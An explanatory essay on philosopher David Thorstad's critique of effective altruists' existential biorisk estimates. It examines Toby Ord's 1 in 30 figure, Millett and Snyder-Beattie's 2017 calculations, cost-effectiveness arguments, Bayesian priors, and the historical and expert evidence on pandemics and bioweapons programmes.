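# David Thorstad's critique of biorisk estimates and of claims that AI will help people build bioweapons

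## The estimates in dispute and how they were made

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who argues that effective altruists greatly overestimate the chance that a biological catastrophe will end humanity or destroy its prospects. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and part of it prioritizes threats to humanity's survival. Thorstad makes his case mainly on his blog, Reflective Altruism, where he also disputes the more recent claim that AI models will substantially help people build biological weapons.

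Biorisk is the risk of harm from disease agents, whether they arise in nature, escape from a laboratory or serve as weapons. Thorstad's critique is mainly about existential biorisk, the small part of biorisk that consists of existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers its long-term potential. Even terrible pandemics can fall far short of that. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), a paper at the centre of this dispute, puts the death toll of the 1918 flu at more than 50 million and that of smallpox over the twentieth century at perhaps ten times as many. Humanity survived both. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a forum post about language models, pointed out that AI could make bioterrorism easier and lead to a great many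 deaths even if the chance of extinction stayed tiny.

The usual justification for spending heavily to prevent something so unlikely is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, or nearly most, in deciding what to do now. In *David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert trace this view to a comparison the philosopher Derek Parfit made between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is the larger one. Parfit thought going from 99% to 100% was much worse, because it would also prevent future generations from existing.

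The philosopher Nick Bostrom quantified the idea. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, disputes this arithmetic on separate grounds. But it explains how a longtermist can grant that a biological catastrophe is very improbable and still want to pay a lot to prevent it. The probability still matters, because it multiplies everything else in the calculation.

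### Thorstad, his series and his targets

Before Vanderbilt, Thorstad spent three years at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with ties to effective altruism, on a contract that reserved half his time for longtermism. He told Pierson and Gibert that he admires the movement's work on poverty and global health, and that he saw the longtermist turn as a move to "something less impactful and less supported by evidence". He also credits effective altruists with warning about pandemics before COVID-19, but he disputes the further claim that a pandemic might cause human extinction.

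Thorstad's series "Exaggerating the risks" examines leading estimates of existential risk that he thinks are inflated. After an introduction, Parts 2 to 5 cover climate change, and Parts 6 to 8 cover a report by Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. Thorstad turns to biorisk in Part 9, and through Part 11 he collects a dozen reasons for doubt, many of them from biosecurity and public health experts. He challenges Millett and Snyder-Beattie in Part 12 and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in Part 13, dated 29 December 2023. Later parts cover language models.

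In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)*, Thorstad (2023) explains that he made the case for scepticism first because he had struggled to get effective altruists to tell him exactly what the threat was. He then asked whether their arguments could overcome that scepticism. This order puts the burden of proof on the people making the estimates. A reader who had not read the three preceding posts might demand less support for the same estimates.

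According to Thorstad, many leading effective altruists put the risk of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1.0% and 3.3%. The top of that range matches Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) of a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. His total for all causes this century is 1 in 6, as reported in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), so engineered pandemics make up about a fifth of it.

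Ord offers these as personal estimates for the next hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum review of the book, says he asks readers to trust only their order of magnitude. That seems a fair standard, and it means his estimate would hold up if the true figure were 1 in 50 but not if it were 1 in 5,000.

Thorstad offers no biorisk estimate of his own. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he explained that he keeps personal probabilities out of his academic papers because he does not think his arguments give adequate grounds for one. Pierson and Gibert recall him saying elsewhere that, if he had to name a number for the total risk from all causes, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below 1 in 6.

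### Three routes to a probability

Ord's 1 in 30 estimate is a judgement, whereas Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published the calculations behind their estimates in the journal *Health Security*. Thorstad describes their paper as the most-cited discussion of existential biorisk.

They rank biological threats on a six-step scale, from small "incidents" up to global catastrophe, which they loosely define as 100 million deaths, and existential risk, which they equate with total extinction. The lower steps have a historical record, which suggests about one incident a year, with at most tens of deaths. They found 18 cases of actual or possible biological warfare between 1915 and 2000, or roughly a 20% chance in any year. They cut this to 10% because many of the cases occurred during great-power wars, which are infrequent. The top two steps have no historical record, so they try three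 indirect methods.

In 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford answered a survey about the probability of various disasters before 2100. Their median estimate was 2% for extinction through an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for extinction through a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report these as a range of 0.0005 to 0.02 per century, which is a little misleading because the lower figure is for natural pandemics and the upper is for engineered ones. (Thorstad's working paper misprints the lower figure as 0.005.) The survey has the advantage of asking directly about extinction, but nobody had checked beforehand how well the respondents' stated probabilities matched outcomes, and the results were not corrected for who chose to answer. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the answers "likely highly subjective and unreliable".

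**Gain-of-function research.** These are experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. A 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the annual chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie scale this up in two steps:

- They double it, because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents.
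- They multiply by four, on the assumption that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States.

That gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of such a pandemic worldwide each year. They then assume that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to existential catastrophe, so the annual risk of existential catastrophe is between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷.

This estimate depends almost entirely on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit is "somewhat arbitrary", though they think it errs on the cautious side. Gryphon's own estimates of outbreak deaths go no higher than 80 million, and the highest estimate it cites from others is a billion, both far short of extinction. The 1 in 10,000 therefore has to account for whatever might make a pandemic worse than anything in those assessments, such as scientists who intend harm or a civilization that collapses and never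 recovers.

Under a power law, events become rarer by the same factor each time their size is multiplied by a given amount. If attacks that kill a thousand people are thirty times rarer than attacks that kill one, attacks that kill a million are thirty times rarer again. Very large events are therefore rare, but not vanishingly so. The chance that an event kills more than *x* people is *x* raised to a negative power, and the exponent determines how quickly that chance falls as *x* grows. Earlier researchers had found that deaths from terrorism and from war roughly follow this pattern.

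The exponent for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons is about 0.5. The chance that a given attack kills more than 5 billion people is therefore 5 billion to the power −0.5, or 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, for instance through the breakdown of society. This gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

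For war, the exponent is 0.41, estimated from 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. A new war starts roughly every two years. They assume that biological weapons would be responsible in a tenth of these extreme cases, and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction. Multiplying these figures (0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1) gives an extinction risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

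The two exponents are close, but the calculation extrapolates so far beyond the data that a small difference between them changes the result greatly. Using the war exponent in the terrorism calculation raises the estimate more than sevenfold. Thorstad has separate objections to this kind of extrapolation.

Ord's estimate covers a century, so the annual figures have to be multiplied by 100 for comparison, which is accurate enough for probabilities this small. The survey covers 92 years, which is close enough to a century that it needs no adjustment.

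| Estimate | Risk per century | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1 in 30 |
| Survey, engineered pandemics | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| Power law, terrorism | 0.014% | about 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law, war | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Gain-of-function research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Ord, natural pandemics | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Survey, natural pandemics | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |

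The survey's estimate for engineered pandemics is close to Ord's, and both are matters of opinion. The calculated figures are at least 200 times lower than his, and the bottom of the gain-of-function range is about 20,000 times lower. Part of the gap arises because each calculation covers only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen, while Ord's figure covers them all. But adding the top of the gain-of-function range to the figures for terrorism and war, and ignoring any double counting, gives only about 1 in 3,700, still more than a hundred times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. Ord also counts permanent collapse, not just extinction, which makes his category somewhat broader, though the calculations already allow for some of that.

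### What the numbers were for

Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted these probabilities so that they could estimate the cost of saving a life-year. They divide a programme's cost by the number of life-years it is expected to save, C/(N × L × R). C is $250 billion, their figure for a century of bringing the world's health systems up to minimal international standards. N is the expected number of catastrophes per century. L is the number of life-years lost in each, which they round to 10¹⁶, assuming that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for 1.6 million years. R is the share of the risk that the spending removes. They set R at 1% for existential risk and 20% for smaller attacks, because they expect a weapon capable of ending humanity to be built with medical defences in mind.

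On the terrorism estimate, spending $250 billion would save life-years at about $18 each. The power-law estimates together range from $18 to $50 per life-year, the survey estimates from 12.5 cents to $5, and the gain-of-function estimates from $31 to $1,600. By the same method, preventing attacks that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people costs $250,000 or more per life-year. The paper's main conclusion is therefore that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times more cost-effective than standard biosecurity, even at the lowest estimate of the risk. That result depends mostly on the number of future lives it counts. The margin is smaller against the best global health charities, which Thorstad estimates cost about $100 per life-year, a figure within the gain-of-function range.

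If future lives count for less, as they would for a government that cares mainly about people now alive, whether the spending is worthwhile depends on which estimate of the risk is right. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeat their calculations with future benefits discounted at 5% a year, and compare the results with the $100,000 per healthy life-year that rich countries typically accept in medicine. The survey figures give a cost of $1,300 to $52,000, which is still below that threshold. The power-law figures give $190,000 to $500,000, and the gain-of-function figures give even higher costs. They calculate that the spending pays for itself if the risk is above 0.0001 a year, or 1% per century. The range that Thorstad attributes to leading effective altruists starts at 1% per century, and every calculated estimate in the paper is well below that.

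Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figures first guesses at an order of magnitude and warn that the true values could be many orders of magnitude away. They want further assessment of the risk before anyone commits large sums on evidence this weak. But they argue that the uncertainty is not reassuring, because when an estimate is very close to zero, doubt about it is mostly a reason to think the risk might be higher.

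They acknowledge that their calculations, which use historical data, leave out what worries them most, technology that could one day put advanced bioweapons within reach of many more people. They cite the astronomer Martin Rees as giving humanity about a 50% chance of extinction, largely because of such technologies (Thorstad reports the same figure as the chance of civilizational collapse, a considerably weaker claim). But they don't include such conjectures in their models, because the supporting arguments "would be far more contentious" than the historical data. The case for Ord's figure, which is a hundred or more times higher than theirs, has to rest mostly on those arguments.

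## Whether the published arguments support the numbers

Thorstad objects that the people who give the high estimates have hardly argued for them. He says this of Millett and Snyder-Beattie in Part 12 of his series and of Ord in Part 13. His objection is to the support for the estimates, so it could be correct even if the risk were 1 in 30.

Thorstad concludes that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, and that even these low figures have little credible support. In criticizing the methods behind them, he notes that the thousand-page Gryphon assessment used for the gain-of-function estimate never mentions existential risk.

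Thorstad also thinks that power-law estimates of existential biorisk have substantial problems. One is that nobody can check whether the exponent stays the same for attacks far larger than any on record. If the exponent is larger for those attacks, the estimate is too high, but new technology could also make the exponent smaller.

Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that survey answers about human extinction are scattered so widely that they look like noise. He added that if the true value is tiny, averaging will overstate it, because large answers dominate the average. This second point applies less to the 2008 survey, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie used its median, which a few very high answers barely change.

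In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival in our lifetimes at 1% to 3%. This is roughly 70 to 200 times the highest figure that the power-law models gave for a century. So the 2017 paper he co-authored gives little support to the higher estimates, including his own.

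### Ord's chapter

Ord begins with natural pandemics, where he estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000. He reviews the Plague of Justinian, the Black Death, the epidemics that followed Columbus and the 1918 flu, and observes that even the plagues that killed 25 to 50% of a region's people did not bring down civilization across a continent. He adds that humanity and similar species have lasted too long for the natural extinction risk to exceed 0.1% per century. Crowding and travel have since made us more vulnerable and medicine has made us less so, and he finds it hard to say which effect is larger. But if the fossil record implies a risk from disease below 1 in 2,000 per century, that risk would have to have grown at least twentyfold to reach 1%, which he thinks unlikely. He concludes that most of the remaining risk is of a permanent collapse of civilization.

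Thorstad accepts nearly all of this and asks where the 1 in 10,000 comes from. The fossil record only sets a ceiling of 1 in 2,000, which is as consistent with 1 in 10 million as with 1 in 10,000. That ceiling also applies only to extinction, while Ord attributes most of the risk to permanent collapse, about which fossils provide very little evidence. Thorstad remarks that effective altruists often stress how many people could live in the future but seldom how small a probability can be. The correct figure could be 10⁻¹⁰ or lower.

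To show that 1 in 10,000 is a strong claim, Thorstad writes that nobody believes 10,000 re-runs of COVID-19 would produce even one existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, commenting on a copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this very misleading. COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5% of the people it infected, and that rate would be the same in every re-run. Byrnes suggested imagining 10,000 random natural pandemics instead, and asking how many would kill more than half of those infected, or more than 90%, and what would happen then.

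Byrnes is right about the thought experiment, because lethality varies from one pandemic to the next. But he said he did not know the answers to his questions, and Vasco Grilo, who had posted the copy, replied that Thorstad's point was that Ord had not addressed them. The correction removes one reason to think Ord's figure is too high, but gives no reason to accept it. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, a more recent forum post from the biosecurity team at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives a probability below 1 in a million for extinction through natural disease. This does not contradict Ord's 1 in 10,000, which is mostly about collapse, but together the two estimates imply that collapse accounts for almost all of his figure.

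Ord next discusses laboratory research. He describes how fast biotechnology is advancing (the cost of sequencing a genome has fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007), recounts a well-known gain-of-function experiment by the Dutch researcher Ron Fouchier, and lists accidental escapes from laboratories. He concludes that even the highest level of containment is inadequate for pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu "or worse". Thorstad answers that the dispute is not about a repeat of 1918, since nobody thinks such a pandemic has a 1 in 30 chance of ending humanity's prospects. The step from 1918 to an existential catastrophe rests entirely on the words "or worse", which only restate Ord's opinion.

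Some people who share Ord's worry support Thorstad on this point. The sequel to the Coefficient Giving post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, assigns only about 5% of the most extreme biological risk to accidents by well-meaning scientists, on the grounds that creating a doomsday weapon would take malice and careful tuning. The writer says this breakdown rests on "vibes and heuristics". Still, if the 5% applied to Ord's 1 in 30, such accidents would account for 1 in 600, so laboratory escapes, which take up a good part of his chapter, would explain very little of his estimate.

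On state weapons programmes, Ord grants that there is no evidence of any deliberate attempt to create a pathogen that threatens all of humanity, but he suggests that the logic of deterrence could push a superpower or a rogue state to try. Thorstad finds two claims in this suggestion. One is that somebody could build such a pathogen this century, and the other is that a state would want it, even though nuclear weapons already deter enemies and can be aimed. Thorstad does not call either claim false, but he thinks both need a careful argument and that Ord gives them only a sentence.

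Snyder-Beattie has since said more about motive, conceding to 80,000 Hours that the danger to the user's own side is a strong argument against ever releasing a contagious weapon. But he said that a state might hold one in reserve for retaliation, and that weapons programmes develop bureaucratic interests of their own and pursue the nastiest weapon they can make, whether or not it has a strategic use. The second Coefficient Giving post attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to accidental or unauthorized release. This argument is better than Ord's because it does not require a government to decide that a doomsday weapon is worth using, though it leaves open whether anyone could build one.

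Ord also appeals to the power-law pattern in past casualties. Thorstad replies that even the most favourable published estimate based on a power law is orders of magnitude below 1 in 30.

That leaves cheap biotechnology, which probably matters most to Ord's estimate. As techniques become cheaper and easier, more people can use them, which makes it more likely that one of them will want to cause a global disaster. Ord offers the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as proof that such people exist (Thorstad disputes Ord's account of the cult's aims). He then asks what will happen when the people able to create a global pandemic come to include a group like that.

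Thorstad responds that "questions are not arguments". Ord has argued that motives exist and that access is spreading, but not that the techniques people gain access to will be capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The omission matters because the risk is the number of people with the means, multiplied by the fraction who would try, the fraction of attempts that succeed and the fraction of successes that cause an existential catastrophe. Even if the number of people with the means grows a million-fold, the risk can still be negligible if the last factor is close to zero.

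Byrnes objected to this part too, because Ord's estimate runs to 2100 and amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023. Nobody could have empirical support for a claim about 2085, Byrnes argued, so the lack of it is little reason to reject the claim. Grilo replied that forecasters could still use past trends, for instance by comparing the number of laboratory accidents with the falling cost of sequencing, and that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too. Byrnes's point weakens any argument that infers a low risk this century from what amateurs can do today. But it doesn't support 1 in 30 over 1 in 3,000, because a future we can't observe is compatible with both.

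The chapter ends by describing weak international controls on biological weapons and gaps in companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. Thorstad agrees with most of this, but he notes that it concerns how prevention might fail, not the size of the underlying danger.

There may be unpublished arguments. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that when he presses effective altruists for a detailed case, they answer that it would be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. He once asked a senior figure why they did not tell the CIA instead, and got no response. The first Coefficient Giving post likewise mentions examples that its writer will not describe in public, and its stated aim is to share a worldview, not to persuade sceptics. This secrecy may be justified, but outsiders can't tell whether the secret arguments are strong, so they have to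 take the estimate on trust.

### How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

Thorstad judges Ord's chapter by the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. When Pierson and Gibert asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he just means that it is implausible, and that if someone asks why, "we're mostly back to priors". A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence at hand.

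Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much evidence the maxim requires. The prior odds of a claim, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, give the new odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. As an illustration, suppose someone starts by giving an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century a chance of 1 in a million (odds of 1 to 999,999), a prior that neither Thorstad nor Ord has proposed. To raise that probability to 1 in 30 (odds of 1 to 29), the likelihood ratio must be 999,999 ÷ 29, or about 34,500. Someone with a higher prior needs weaker evidence.

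| Illustrative prior | Evidence needed to reach 1 in 30 | Where evidence of 100 to 1 would lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 34,500 to 1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 345 to 1 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 34 to 1 | about 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 | about 3.4 to 1 | about 1 in 2 |

Two people could agree on how strong everything in Ord's chapter is and still differ enormously over his conclusion if they start from different estimates of the risk. A reader who starts at 1 in 100 needs only modest further evidence to accept it, and Ord's familiar facts about leaks and spreading technology might be enough.

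Pierson objected that someone in 1750 who predicted Moon landings or the eradication of smallpox would have sounded absurd and could have offered little evidence, yet would have been right. She granted that most such predictions are false, but suggested that it might still be worth looking for the true ones. Thorstad replied that this depends on how reliably we would recognise a true prediction and how often we would mistake a false one for true. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If an argument for catastrophe would convince us 90% of the time when catastrophe was coming and 10% of the time when it was not, being convinced multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 9. That raises a probability of 1 in a million to only about 1 in 110,000. Five such arguments would together be enough to reach 1 in 30, but only if they were independent, and arguments that all assume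 the same future technology are not.

The conclusion then depends on what the prior should be. Thorstad argues for a low one because species are hard to wipe out, disease has very rarely driven a mammal extinct, and other supposed threats, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war, turned out on examination to be unlikely to cause extinction. He thinks that when we lower our estimates for the threats we can study, we should also lower them for those we can't. Pierson suggested the opposite, that our remaining worry should shift to the threats that are hardest to rule out. Thorstad agreed that if we knew the risk this century was high, it would have to come from such threats, but he sees no independent evidence that it is high. His inference from the threats we can study is reasonable as a judgment on the track record of people who predict doom, but it is weaker as an argument about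 pathogens, since the odds of an asteroid strike have no bearing on what biologists will be able to make in 2085.

A forum user called calebp, who was sympathetic to Thorstad's overall view, thought that Part 13 repeated Ord's error by calling his estimate of 1 in 30 extremely high without justifying that or suggesting an alternative. He wanted Thorstad to say instead that Ord's figure was far above his own prior and that the evidence did not warrant so large an update. Another user, JoshuaBlake, asked how this differed, apart from the Bayesian vocabulary, from Thorstad's statement that Ord must provide especially strong arguments because of expert doubt and a dozen reasons for caution. On re-reading, calebp found the post more reasonable and apologised for missing that passage. He still did not see why Ord's estimate was unreasonable, or what evidence Ord had failed to take into account.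 He sketched the critique he had wanted, with a prior, a list of updates and a final figure, but said that this was probably too much to ask.

Part 13 shows that Ord's chapter contains no derivation of 1 in 30, and Thorstad didn't need a rival estimate to show this. But his series is called "Exaggerating the risks", which implies that the figure is too high. To support that claim, he needs reasons to think the risk is low, which he says are in Parts 9 to 11.

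### What reducing the risk is worth

Thorstad also makes an argument that would apply even if every probability in the 2017 paper were correct. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that averting a biological catastrophe saves 10¹⁶ life-years, or 10 billion people living for about a million years. In "Three mistakes", Thorstad objects that this ignores background risk, the chance that something else ends humanity later. He also objects that they assume spending today makes people safer in the distant future, when at best it may lower the risk this century.

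A century of 10 billion people contains 10¹² life-years. If the total risk of extinction is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to last about 1/*r* centuries, so preventing extinction now saves about 10¹²/*r* life-years. With *r* at 20%, close to many longtermists' estimate for this century, this is 5 × 10¹² life-years, or 2,000 times fewer than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. With *r* at 1%, it is 100 times fewer. The cost of saving a life-year rises by the same factors.

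| Source of the biorisk estimate | Cost per life-year in the 2017 paper | With 20% total risk per century | With 1% total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 | $13 to $50 |
| Gain-of-function research | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| Power laws | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Only the survey figures with 1% total risk beat the $100 per life-year that Thorstad uses as a benchmark for global health charities. (This table repeats his misprint of the survey's lower probability. The correct value would make the upper costs in the survey row $10,000 and $500, which helps his case.) The result is a particular problem for longtermists, because the more dangerous they think every century is, the shorter the future they are trying to protect. They can avoid this problem by assuming that risk is high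 now but will soon fall and stay very low, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis.

Ord replied in a comment on the forum's page for Thorstad's paper. He denied that Millett and Snyder-Beattie had made a mistake, writing that they had given humanity the lifespan of a typical species and that assuming risk stays high would be more contentious. He argued that the nautilus has survived for 500 million years, so even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long would add 1.25 million years to our expected future, more than the million in their rounded figure. Ord granted that if risk stayed high, the benefit of avoiding extinction soon would drop from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'". He also conceded that much of the value in such estimates comes from very long, unlikely futures, and that people might reasonably hesitate to act on them. Another commenter asked him why persistent high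 risk was the more contentious assumption, and called this the heart of the disagreement.

A comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad, makes the related complaint that academic critics of longtermism neglect uncertainty about which model is right. Allowing for that uncertainty changes the figures. A 1% chance that humanity gets its full million years is worth 10¹⁴ life-years, 20 times the expected future under a constant 20% risk per century. The lowest power-law cost would then fall from about $35,000 to about $1,700 per life-year, still well above the charity benchmark. Using Ord's biorisk estimate of 1 in 30 in Thorstad's corrected formula has a larger effect. The cost comes to about $150 per life-year even with a 20% risk in every century, so the size of the biorisk estimate matters a great deal here too.

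## Whether experts and history point to a low risk

Some of the dozen reasons for doubt in Parts 9 to 11 come from the history of disease, and others from the record of weapons programmes and terrorist groups. Thorstad also appeals to expert opinion.

### The record of natural disease

Thorstad notes that the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of disease driving a mammal extinct, a rat on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. The research behind this example found that disease wiped out both of the island's native rat species. According to *Death by hyperdisease* (2008), a news report on the study, black rats brought the pathogen ashore from ships around 1900, and both native species were gone in under a decade. The second extinction hardly affects his point, since both species lived on a single small island and people live almost everywhere. But researchers needed genetic work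 a century later to identify the cause, so the count of confirmed cases probably understates how often disease has driven mammals extinct.

Humanity's survival is better evidence. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2020). Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 10% chance of ending it in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.9 to the power 2,000, or less than 1 in 10⁹⁰. At a risk of 0.001% per century, the chance would be 98%. But this method is poor for distinguishing between low risks. At Ord's ceiling of 0.1% per century, humanity would still have had about a 14% chance of surviving this long.

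Thorstad, like Ord, takes past plagues as evidence that societies are resilient. By Lewis's figures, the Black Death killed about 10% of the world's people and the 1918 flu between 2.5% and 5%. The arrival of Europeans in the Americas is a harder case for this view. The diseases they brought were a major reason Mexico lost around 80% of its native population in the sixteenth century, and some other groups may have lost 98%. Lewis treats this as a partial proof that disease can destroy a civilization, although the rest of the world was unharmed. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, one team in a 2022 forecasting tournament replied that those epidemics struck people with no immunity to diseases that were already common elsewhere. The team argued that in today's connected world, a comparable disaster would need a pathogen new to everyone.

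Thorstad also gives public health as a reason to expect a low risk. He cites an estimate that simple measures such as distancing may have cut cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, and he says vaccines have for the first time ended a global pandemic while it was under way. Most forecasters in the tournament reasoned similarly. Williams reports that several teams used the historical rate of pandemics killing more than 1% of humanity to calculate a 20 to 24% chance of another by 2100. The median forecasts for a natural pandemic of that size were much lower, about 4% among generalists and 8% among biorisk specialists. Forecasters who went below the historical rate most often cited modern medicine.

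Lewis also thinks, though with much uncertainty, that the danger from natural disease has declined. Ord's estimate of that danger is low, so there is little dispute about it. But we can't determine from the record of natural disease what people might make deliberately.

### Weapons and the people who want them

For engineered pandemics, Thorstad relies on the claims that a pathogen able to end humanity would be extremely hard to make and that hardly anyone would want to make one.

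On the first, Thorstad cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who describe several "myths" about synthetic biology, the engineering of new or altered organisms. These include the claims that it could be used to design radically new pathogens and that terrorists want biological weapons to cause mass casualties. Jefferson and colleagues expect any real attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios assume. Thorstad also cites David Sarpong and colleagues, who found little empirical support for alarm about do-it-yourself biology. But Jefferson and colleagues describe the most likely attack, while an estimate of existential risk depends on the least likely ones. They also say that people should not dismiss speculation about the future, but should not present it as scientific fact.

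Specialists disagree about how hard it is to build biological weapons. Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen anonymous biosecurity experts for 80,000 Hours. One said that nature can still do more with pathogens than people can, that states have struggled to build biological weapons and that terrorists have mostly failed. Another thought that the barriers were already fairly low 20 or 30 years ago, and that scholars had overrated them by listening to former Soviet weapons scientists, who naturally exaggerated the skill their work required. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away thinking that biological weapons are difficult to make.

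Natural selection favours pathogens that reproduce well, as Lewis points out, rather than those that do the most harm to their hosts, so deliberate design could in principle produce something worse than nature does. But the best-known experiment, the Dutch gain-of-function research that Ord describes, is less frightening than its reputation. The strain it produced spread less well than seasonal flu, and none of the animals that caught it through the air died.

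Ord emphasizes the size of the Soviet bioweapons programme, which had more than a dozen secret laboratories and 9,000 scientists. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how little it achieved. He quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that in 20 years the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a war, or even a battle. A forum user called Larks replied that the most dangerous work would also have been the most secret, so this assessment shouldn't reassure us much. The public sources are poor. Lewis's notes on the programme draw partly on defectors, and although Russia admitted in 1992 that offensive research had continued after the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, it now denies this. Still, secrecy makes it harder to know what the programme achieved, but it isn't evidence that the programme succeeded.

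A bigger problem for Thorstad is that his expert applies a military standard. An army wants a weapon that it can aim and control and that works better than the ones it already has. A pathogen could meet none of these requirements and still cause a terrible pandemic. The programme's military failure is therefore weak evidence that its scientists could not have made something that threatened everyone.

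One of the experts whom Franz and Alexanian interviewed said that the Soviet Union developed a contagious weapon, so the danger to a country's own people will not always deter it from developing one. Lewis, however, cites a statistical study by Horowitz and Narang suggesting that states with nuclear weapons are less likely to pursue biological ones. That supports Thorstad's point that nuclear weapons already serve as a deterrent, although the Soviet Union built a huge biological programme despite having thousands of nuclear weapons.

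Byrnes extended his objection about the biology of 2085 to weapons programmes, since the Soviet programme had only the science of its day. An anonymous expert in Franz and Alexanian's series made a similar point with the atomic bomb. Before 1945, people estimated what one bomb could do from experience with conventional explosives, and their estimates were wildly wrong for the atomic bomb. The comparison is a good warning against relying on past casualties. But physicists could describe the chain reaction that would make an atomic bomb work before anyone built one. Thorstad is asking for a comparable account of how biology could end humanity, and the example of the bomb gives no reason to assume one exists.

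**Contagion.** Peeter Laas, a gene technologist who had spent 13 years on the biological advisory board of an EU member state, supported Thorstad in the comments on Part 13. He argued that the Soviet Union stockpiled tons of material because an attack needs a large delivery system, and that a lone attacker could cause a regional incident at most. Jeff Kaufman, who works on preventing engineered pandemics, answered that this overlooks contagion, because people who catch a contagious disease spread it themselves. Kaufman is right, so an attacker wouldn't need a stockpile in the cases that matter most. It would still be difficult to make a contagious pathogen far deadlier than any we know.

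Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that Ord cites, killed 22 people in chemical attacks and tried but failed to make a biological weapon. Thorstad says that the cult did not seek to destroy humanity, and that the research is clear enough that Ord should have known this. JWS, a forum user who was critical of much of Thorstad's series, thought Thorstad had examined this case successfully. If Thorstad is right, Ord loses his best example of an organized group with both technical skills and the wish to end humanity.

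A group might cause extinction without wanting to, though. Someone who released a contagious pathogen to kill many people could kill far more than they intended if the pathogen were dangerous enough. So the rarity of people who want extinction lowers the risk less than it first appears to, and Thorstad's case depends more on how hard such a pathogen would be to make.

### What specialists believe

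In Part 13, Thorstad writes that most experts are "deeply skeptical" of Ord's 1 in 30 estimate. A commenter called ClimateDoc checked the evidence in Part 10 and found two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts convened by one of those authors. Thorstad replied that he considered the claim uncontroversial, and asked Laas to say so publicly. JWS objected that this was not an answer, since Thorstad had not said how many experts there were or what share of them agreed with him. JWS added that Thorstad often criticizes effective altruists for the same kind of overconfidence.

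Laas himself could not see the risk coming near 1% by 2100 unless laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens spread unnecessarily. He thought the main source of danger was research meant to produce defences. Kaufman replied that the effective altruists he knew also considered such research harmful. In any case, one sympathetic specialist's opinion could not have shown what most specialists think.

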